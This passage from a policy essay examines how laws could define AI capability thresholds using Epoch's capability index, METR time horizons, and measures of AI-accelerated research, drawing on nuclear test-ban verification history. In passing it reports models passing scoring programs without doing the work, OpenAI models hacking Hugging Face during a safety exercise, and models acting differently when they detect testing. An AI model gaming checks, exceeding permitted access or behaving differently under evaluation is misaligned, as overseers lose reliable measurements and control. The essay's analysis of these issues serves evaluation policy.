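The principal-component method needs a result for every model on every benchmark. This is hard to get over several years, because people rarely run a 2026 model on a 2019 test that is too easy for it. Examiners have long had a similar problem when they compare students who took different exams. They solve it with item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together.

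The research group Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates models with capability near D. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch illustrates slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a shallow slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a steep slope of 0.21.

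| Capability of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The index can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. A model tested only on WeirdML that scored 39% would be rated about 140, and one tested only on ARC-AGI that scored 72% would be rated about 150. In practice, the index requires at least four informative results for each model, because a single score is a noisy measure.

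Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the approach with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The resulting ranking broadly matched what the models' users would expect. *Messier* (2026) then ranked 74 of the same models from a different collection of tests, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. This is good evidence that the index measures something real. But at that correlation, the two rankings would disagree on the order of roughly one pair of models in six, and a legal dispute would probably involve one of those pairs.

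Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model, though they acknowledge that this is not true. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its number predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. It publishes a separate index for cyber ability, which would be more useful to a legislator worried about hacking.

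The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that not tying the index to an outside quantity lets it combine many benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret. Unlike a blood alcohol level, which measures a physical quantity, an index value of 155 has meaning only in relation to other models and tests.

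Epoch AI's scale is also too imprecise for a regulator to separate models with similar scores. In its 2026 figures, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% range of roughly 159 to 165 for each. A legal threshold of 162 would regulate only Claude Fable 5, although the data do not support a distinction between the two. A model's score can also change when the model has not, because Epoch recalculates all scores together. One of its tables gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.1, while Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives 154.0. A threshold of 153.5 would regulate the model under the second score but not the first.

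### How benchmarks wear out

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later model had tools that those in the original test lacked, but the benchmark became much easier for AI models in under two years.

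A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, so its results no longer separate them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the ceiling. That rule is probably too lenient, because it would keep HumanEval, on which the three strongest models in their table score 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, even though they doubt that the test still distinguishes frontier models.

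Contamination happens when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, so the model can answer from memory. A developer may also train to the test without copying any questions, by giving a model heavy practice on tasks of the same type. The score then rises faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

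In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified, which it had introduced in 2024, was no longer useful. Epoch gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so the total error is hard to estimate. The Joint Research Centre had published the proposal to use this benchmark in EU law four months before OpenAI reached its conclusion.

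Statistical methods can keep a scale useful for longer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) drops every question that the three strongest reference models all answer correctly and estimates ability from the rest. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the cost of AI services, links one generation of tests to the next using ten benchmarks that have scores for both old and recent models. Both methods base comparisons on fewer questions, and neither can remove contamination from those questions.

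Private tests resist contamination better, but outsiders cannot check them. According to an unofficial summary titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks so that developers can assess themselves, but suggest that the regulator also hold hidden questions to catch cheating.

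When a benchmark's managers replace tests that have become too easy, they can also change what the overall score measures. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, replaced saturated knowledge tests in its index with business tasks such as producing documents and spreadsheets. For one of the new tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro judges which of two models did better, so a competitor's product helps to decide the ranking. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index again and stopped one coding test from failing answers that were correct but slow. These changes improved the index, but each would also have changed the meaning of a statute that referred to "a score of 50 on the index".

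### A fixed line or one that follows the frontier

A legislature can set the threshold at a fixed score or at a stated distance behind the best model. Epoch AI's figures show how far the two diverge as the best score rises. GPT-5 led with 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 in June 2026. Between the beginning of October and June, seven models in turn took the lead. Epoch calculates that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release and that no later model has led for much more than three months.

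Suppose a law had covered every model within 10 points of the leader. In August 2025 the line would have been at 140, and the law would have covered GPT-5, which led with 150, and Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 144. By June 2026 the line would have risen to 152.5, and both models would have dropped out of the law because competitors had improved, even though neither model had become any safer. A fixed line at 150 would still cover GPT-5, along with a growing number of newer models.

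Because the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve, Hobbhahn and colleagues want the benchmarks, reference model and line updated every six months. At the recent pace of progress, the reference model would usually lose its lead before the next update. If the study had used o1-preview instead of GPT-4o as the reference model, the number of models on or above the line would have fallen from nine to two.

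A fixed threshold suits a law about a particular harm and is also less affected by saturation. If the threshold is 60% on some test, it still works when the newest models all score 98%, because they are all clearly above it. Contamination still matters, but its main effect is to raise some models above the threshold when their real ability is below it.

Human performance is also a moving standard, because people do better as their tools improve. *From AGI to ASI* points out that people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by first building one. The paper therefore requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

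That baseline doesn't change over time, but nobody could assemble it for a test. A regulator might instead use the actual record of a research field from 2010 to 2020, although current models have been trained on the results. Epoch's general index doesn't help, because it rates models relative to other models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds human results to the same kind of data and scores each test-taker on four abilities instead of one. A court could use such a scale to see that a model was ahead of a stated group of people on some abilities and behind on others, but the statute would still have to specify on how many of the four the model must be ahead.

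## Length of task and speed of AI research as measures

An index value such as 155 has no unit, so a legislator can't easily explain why inspections should begin there. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, avoids this problem by measuring AI models in hours of human work. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR has also tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which is relevant to the Sanders-Casar bill's ban on systems that can "greatly accelerate" that research.

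### Calculating a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all in software and related fields. The easiest took people a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster. The method has three steps:

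1. Skilled people with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The original study used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours, and its researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
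3. The researchers fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero, to the model's results.

The curve is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Epoch's index uses a curve of the same shape, but Epoch infers a test's difficulty from models' scores, whereas METR bases difficulty on how long people take.

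Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86. The curve then gives these predictions:

| Time the task takes people | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

Time horizons are averages over many tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

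A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. S. 2938's definition of superintelligence refers to AI that operates on its own over long periods, which is a different property, because a slow system could work unattended for a month on an easy task.

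GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon doubled about every seven months over that period. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

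The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere between 17 and 92. Such an error would affect all models in much the same way, so their ranking would stay the same, but it would matter for a statute that sets its threshold at a fixed number of hours.

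### Where the hours mislead

Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, presents task length as a basis for forward-looking AI policy and notes that it is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the evidence on AI. The measure appeals to lawmakers because a senator can have an opinion on whether a machine that does a week of an engineer's work needs a licence. The scale also has no maximum in principle, so unlike a benchmark with a top score, it should stay useful as AI systems improve.

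In practice, people have to do the tasks first so that their length can be measured. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer tasks. But if a law set its threshold at a year of work, or 2,000 hours, timing three successful people on each of 30 such tasks would take 180,000 paid hours, about 70 times as many as the original study used. It would also take at least a year, during which the horizon would double more than three times at the recent pace.

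Longer tasks are also harder to mark. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the models had satisfied the scoring program without doing the work properly.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, and the gap for some newer models is larger. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% but only about 70 minutes at 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would need many more tasks, nearly all of them very short. Which rate a law should use depends on the harm. Succeeding half the time is enough to do serious damage in burglary but not enough to be useful in accounting.

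The hours also depend on who is timed. These people are skilled but new to the project. When METR had contractors repeat jobs from its own software projects, they took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might therefore take an insider between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

Equal multiples of task length also don't mean equal increases in difficulty. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a legislator who treated the first increase as a warning would have overreacted.

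METR's figures, like Epoch's, change when it recalculates them. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, so a threshold of 13 hours would have covered the model in February but not in March.

### A sample clause

A legislature that wanted to use the measure anyway could write something like this:

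> A developer shall notify the Department within 14 days of learning that an AI agent it has trained has a time horizon of 40 hours or more on the Department's task suite. The time horizon is the human completion time at which a logistic curve, fitted to the agent's results on the suite, gives a 50 percent chance of success. The human completion time of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by at least three people who completed it, each of whom had five years' experience in the field and had not worked on the project before.

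The last sentence resembles California's drink-driving law, which sets the conversion from breath alcohol to blood alcohol. A developer could not avoid the rule by arguing that an insider would have finished the task in a fifth of the time.

Now take an invented agent that is strong at code and weak elsewhere. Its horizon is 60 hours on software tasks and two hours on everything else, such as legal drafting and planning experiments. Assume that both curves have the β of 0.86 used above. The agent's horizon on the whole suite then depends on how many of the tasks are software:

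| Share of software tasks in the suite | Agent's overall horizon | Must the developer notify? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 48 hours | Yes |
| 80% | about 36 hours | No |
| 50% | about 11 hours | No |

The changeover comes at about 83%, so the official who chooses the tasks decides the case, even though the clause has a precise number and formula. METR's suite is mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so a department that adopted it would catch this agent, but one that tried to represent the whole economy fairly would miss it.

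One fix is to calculate a separate horizon for each field and require notification if the agent reaches 40 hours in any of a few named fields, including software and cybersecurity. The agent is then covered regardless of what else is in the suite. Another fix is to require 40 hours in most of ten fields, which would exempt the agent. The any-field version suits a law about hacking or about AI that builds better AI, since the agent's coding skill is what makes it dangerous in those areas. The most-fields version is closer to the later Sanders-Casar wording, "most domains", but a system capable of breaking into banks could remain exempt for years.

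Current models look much like the invented agent. METR's November update included open-ended work as well as tasks that a program can mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, her employer. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

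The measurement error is also large enough to put an agent on the wrong side of the clause's threshold. If the human times were off by the factor of 2.3, an agent measured at 60 hours could really be at 26. A ban would need a safer rule, such as requiring the bottom of the confidence interval to be above 40 hours.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Unlike the time horizon, which describes a model, research acceleration describes what happens when a company uses its models. The most detailed outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing power, staff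 surveys and records of code changes, and held about 15 interviews.

METR compared the growth rate of Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it was significantly uncertain how much of the speed-up came from AI.

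Staff gave a much larger number for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. Both numbers could be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work overall would go about twice as fast, because people would spend most of their time on the remaining 45%. But the surveys deserve little weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that such a survey provided little evidence, partly because its sample was small and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them.

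The public can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That danger is real, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in protecting its trade secrets. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access depends on company policy, so a company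 that disliked the findings could refuse the next request.

A clause based on METR's method might read, "a developer whose models improve on the Department's index at twice the base rate or more, where AI causes most of the increase". Each part would be contested. METR's data give an estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so they would not show whether it had reached "twice".

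The base period matters even more. Epoch AI found that progress on its index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, so METR compared Anthropic with a period that was already fast. Compared with the two years before April 2024, Anthropic's pace would look more than three times as fast, assuming the company had followed the general trend. If the base period instead moved forward every year, a company that doubled its pace and held it there would show no acceleration by the following year.

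The cause of an acceleration would be the hardest part to prove. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the recent one. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. A company could also double its pace by hiring well or copying a competitor, and neither would give a regulator worried about AI that improves itself a reason to object.

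The clause would also regulate a company, while the Sanders-Casar bill bans a system. The same model might double the speed of research at a laboratory with plenty of chips for experiments and barely change it at a university. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to use a company's speed-up to show that a particular model has the capacity to "greatly accelerate" research.

### OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks

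*Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update from OpenAI, estimates how often the company's agents complete unaided the tasks that its researchers give them. Between March and October, the estimated share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures look far below a horizon of a working week, since 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours. Most of the difference may come from who is being timed. If insiders work 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, a task that takes METR's contractors 40 hours would take OpenAI's staff roughly two to eight, and the two measurements roughly agree. Naam finds a larger gap. He estimates that at 80% success the agents' horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, respectively 33 and 41 times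 shorter than benchmark-based estimates. The difference in speed between insiders and newcomers would not explain all of that, so the messiness of real work probably accounts for some of it too. However, his benchmark figures are extrapolated from index scores.

A weakness of OpenAI's rate as a legal measure is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. If researchers delegated 150 monitoring tasks and 50 coding tasks, the overall success rate would be about 66%. With those numbers reversed, it would be about 39%. A company near a 50% threshold could get below it by giving its agents harder work, which researchers would naturally do anyway as the agents improved.

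The rate also doesn't show whether research as a whole is faster. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The same report puts growth on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 since late 2024. That is about 17% higher, much less than the near doubling at Anthropic, though the two comparisons use different periods and tests.

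The success rate would work better in a reporting duty. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI laboratories to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. A statute could require them to report success rates for each kind of work as well as the overall rate, so that a change in the mix of work would be visible.

### A speed-up that has happened or one that is coming

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that is met if the company either observes or expects the speed-up. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

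METR's staff were more willing to say that the speed-up had already been observed. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement makes little difference under Anthropic's policy, because either route is enough, but under a statute that counted only observed acceleration, it could decide whether the company owed any duty.

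A trigger based on observed progress gives a court evidence to examine, but it comes late. By the time a year of scores shows a doubling, the models that caused it are already being used to develop their successors. A trigger based on expected progress comes earlier but relies on the company's own forecast. It also penalises candid companies, because a rival with the same data and a more modest forecast would not meet the trigger. Anthropic's statement has some credibility because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, although investors may also like to hear that progress is speeding up.

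The EU's duty to notify the Commission about large training runs can already apply based on the compute a provider expects to use. This works because the provider decides how much compute to use, whereas nobody decides how much a future model will speed up research.

A legislature could specify the forecasting method instead of leaving it to the company. For example, the law could treat a doubling as expected if the trend of the last two quarters, continued, would produce one within the next two. A company at 1.4 times the base rate in the first quarter and 1.7 times in the second would be on course for 2.0 in the third, so its duties would start in the summer instead of the autumn. The forecast might be wrong, since a one-off improvement in training methods would produce the same two numbers. A legislature could accept that risk for a duty to admit inspectors or delay a training run, but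 not for a criminal ban.

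## Testing procedures that turn a measurement into a legal finding

A measurement can settle a legal case only if both sides accept the method behind it. The United States and the Soviet Union lacked an agreed method for measuring nuclear tests. Their *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, banned underground weapon tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. Nobody disputed the limit, but American officials spent most of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding it.

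### How 150 kilotons could look like 470

Under the treaty, each country checked the other's tests with its own equipment. American stations outside the Soviet Union measured the magnitude of an explosion's P waves, the pressure waves that arrive first, and analysts converted the magnitude into a yield. Their formula came from past explosions of known yield, mostly in Nevada. But hot rock deep under Nevada weakens P waves, and the rock under the main Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, is cooler, so the same bomb registers as stronger there.

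Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published formulas for the two sites, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y

The Semipalatinsk formula gives a magnitude of 6.08 for a test of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. Conversely, a Soviet analyst who applied the Semipalatinsk formula to a 470-kiloton American test would have judged it legal.

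American analysts could correct for the geology by subtracting a fixed amount from each Soviet magnitude. This is how a 150-kiloton Soviet test would look with different corrections:

| Amount subtracted from the magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 470 kilotons |
| 0.2 | about 260 kilotons |
| 0.35 | about 170 kilotons |
| 0.4 | about 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | about 130 kilotons |

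Evernden and Marsh (1987) report in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* that the US government adopted a constant of 0.2 in 1977, although the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification* that the Air Force's reviewers wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. That is reasonable for a military planner, but it meant that legal tests near the limit would look like violations. The reviewers' choice of constant in effect put the burden of proof on the Soviet Union.

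Critics on the other side thought that any correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that tests of about 300 kilotons had become nominally legal. The suspicion was understandable, because the government had changed its method after seeing the results, but the geology supports the correction. The government also kept its version of the formula classified, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation behind the accusations.

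The estimates were uncertain even with the right correction. American officials described their method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, noted that about half of all tests exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would appear to exceed it, and recommended looking at the whole pattern of tests. One set of estimates for the six largest Soviet explosions at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986 ranged from 140 to 161 kilotons and averaged almost exactly 150. A country cheating by a factor of two would have produced a very different pattern.

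### What the two governments agreed in 1990

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic stations with CORRTEX, an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments agreed to try out their methods together. They held tests in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and scientists from each country took measurements at the other's site.

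According to van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX put the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while the Soviet news agency reported that distant seismic stations had put it at 140. The State Department declared the test legal, and the American negotiator said the Soviets had no problem with it. He was probably right, since CORRTEX had a claimed error of about 30%. But the result was awkward for the United States, which was now asking for the tolerance it had denied the Soviet Union.

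The 1990 protocol to the treaty did not choose between the methods. It allowed the verifying country to use either or both on any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and it also provided for on-site inspections, starting at 35 kilotons. Several of its other rules would be useful in an AI agreement:

- Each country could test only at named sites, so a calibration for one site would not have to cover unfamiliar rock.
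- Explosions within a circle two kilometres wide and within a tenth of a second counted as one test, and their yields were added together. An AI law needs a similar rule for a thousand cooperating copies of a model.
- If a test had an unusual layout, the verifying country could demand a "reference test" with a standard layout for comparison.
- If the testing country moved a test by more than a minute of latitude or longitude, or raised its planned yield above the 50-kiloton line, the verifying country could choose its methods again. If it then decided to measure, the test had to wait at least 180 days.

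The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, about seven weeks after the last Soviet test, so the agreed method came too late to settle anything about Soviet testing. Van der Vink and Paine argue that measurement was never the main obstacle, because the American institutions that judged whether a test ban was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a ban and had its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan, so he had a stake too. But a former Defense Department official similarly wrote in 1988 that some colleagues welcomed the limitations of CORRTEX as a way to delay a full ban. Governments that dislike an AI agreement could likewise keep finding faults with its tests.

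Seismologists could discover that a formula was wrong because a bomb has a true yield, which the country that explodes it can find to within about 10% by analysing the radioactive debris. AI testing has no such check, since no laboratory can compare a model's test score for planning experiments, for example, with its true ability. An AI law would therefore have to define the ability partly by the procedure that measures it, as California did with its breath-test conversion.

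### What an AI protocol has to fix

The protocol should start with the tasks. The tester could publish some for practice and base the finding on hidden ones, which are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Vanschoren (2025) reports in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that MLCommons, an industry group, mixes public and private prompts in its AILuminate safety test to prevent gaming. Vanschoren also warns that many safety tests contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable, and wants specialists such as biologists and security experts to help design the tests.

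The hidden tasks will leak or become too easy, so the tester has to replace some of them regularly. The new tasks will rarely be exactly as hard as the old ones. To keep the threshold equally strict, the tester can give both sets to the same few models. If models that solve 50% of the old set solve 42% of the new one, a 50% threshold should become 42%.

Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, affects AI test results much as the type of rock affected estimates of explosive yield in the test-ban dispute. Weak elicitation makes any model look less capable. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, OpenAI's o3 would have met a legal threshold of 80% only when testers used the larger of their two computing budgets. The protocol should therefore set a minimum effort, such as two engineers working for four weeks with a stated budget and every tool that customers can buy. It should also let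 the regulator try harder and use the better result, since a determined attacker would do the same.

Any comparison with people needs a measured human baseline, which has its own error. Suppose 40 specialists solve 50% of the tasks on average, and their individual scores typically differ from that average by 15 points. The average is then uncertain by almost five points in either direction. If the tester measured a new group of specialists every year, the threshold would change for reasons unrelated to AI. The law could avoid this by specifying who takes part, what they are paid and which tools they may use, and then fixing the resulting number for several years.

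The date of the test matters because a model can do harm before its release. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face during a safety exercise. But a full four-week test at every stage of training would halt development. The protocol could require a short automated test each time the training compute doubles, a full test before staff start using the model for their own work, and a shorter check before release of whatever the developer has changed since the full test.

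Models also improve after testing, as users find better prompts and build better tools. Suppose earlier models gained up to 12 percentage points in the year after their tests. A regulator who wants to intervene before a model reaches 50% would then have to act when it scores 38%. The finding should expire after that year, even if the developer has not changed the model, because the 12-point margin covers only that period.

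Some changes to a model should bring the expiry forward. The EU's rule for modified models depends on the added compute, so it would not cover a round of reinforcement learning that uses little compute. A trigger based on behaviour would be better. The collection of studies that includes Vanschoren's, published by the European Commission's science service, contains a proposal to classify modified models as new ones based on changes in their behaviour. A developer could rerun a short test after each modification and repeat the full test if the score rose by more than, say, five points.

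A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so testers should make their tasks look like ordinary use and compare the results with the model's behavior after deployment.

### What 44 out of 100 proves

Suppose a law covers any model that can solve at least half of a certain kind of task. The tester draws 100 tasks at random, and the model solves 44. The score is below 50%, but another draw of tasks might have given 38 or 51. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well:

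(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.44), n is the number of tasks (100), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 35% to 54%, so the model's true rate could be on either side of the line. The verdict depends on who has to prove what:

| Rule | Score at which the law applies | Verdict at 44 |
|---|---|---|
| The raw score decides | 50 or more | The law does not apply |
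| The regulator must prove that the model is over the line | 60 or more | The law does not apply |
| The developer must prove that the model is under the line | 41 or more | The law applies |

A model that scored 55 would be covered under the first and third rules but not the second. A statute that sets the line at 50% without assigning the burden of proof does not settle whether a model scoring from 41 to 59 is covered.

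More tasks would narrow the interval. If the model solved 176 of 400 tasks, also 44%, the interval would run from about 39% to 49%, and the developer could prove that the model was under the threshold. But similar tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If the original 100 tasks came from 20 software projects, and the model tended to solve either all or none of the tasks in a project, the result would be little more precise than one from 20 unrelated tasks. The interval would widen to roughly 25% to 65%.

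The rules also need to limit how many times a developer can run the test. A model that solves half of all tasks has about a 3% chance of scoring 40 or less out of 100. If its developer can run the test ten times with fresh tasks and submit the lowest score, the chance of submitting a score of 40 or less rises to about 25%. The developer should have to register each test beforehand and report every result.

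None of this corrects for weak elicitation, because the interval covers only sampling error. More seismic stations could not have corrected for the rock under Nevada, and a model that testers have set up badly will do badly whether they give it 100 tasks or 4,000.

### Who makes the finding

Testing by the developer costs the least, since the developer already has the model, the staff and the computers, but it also has the most to lose from an unwelcome result. California relies on developers to assess their own models. That is tolerable when the consequence is a duty to publish and follow a plan, but a company could hardly be the judge of whether its own product was illegal.

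Independent evaluators have less to gain from a low score than the developer does, but they depend on the developer for access and sometimes for permission to publish, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic. A company may also choose a lenient evaluator if the choice is left to it. The law could prevent this by having the regulator assign evaluators and by giving those evaluators a right of access.

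Government institutes can have both independence and legal powers, as the US Department of Energy would under S. 2938. Britain's AI Security Institute developed Inspect, a testing framework that works with many companies' models. Shared tools like this let a second laboratory repeat a test under the same conditions. A government also has a conflict of interest if it is a customer of AI companies or wants its own country's companies to win. The Pentagon's part in the test-ban dispute shows how such a conflict can affect technical advice.

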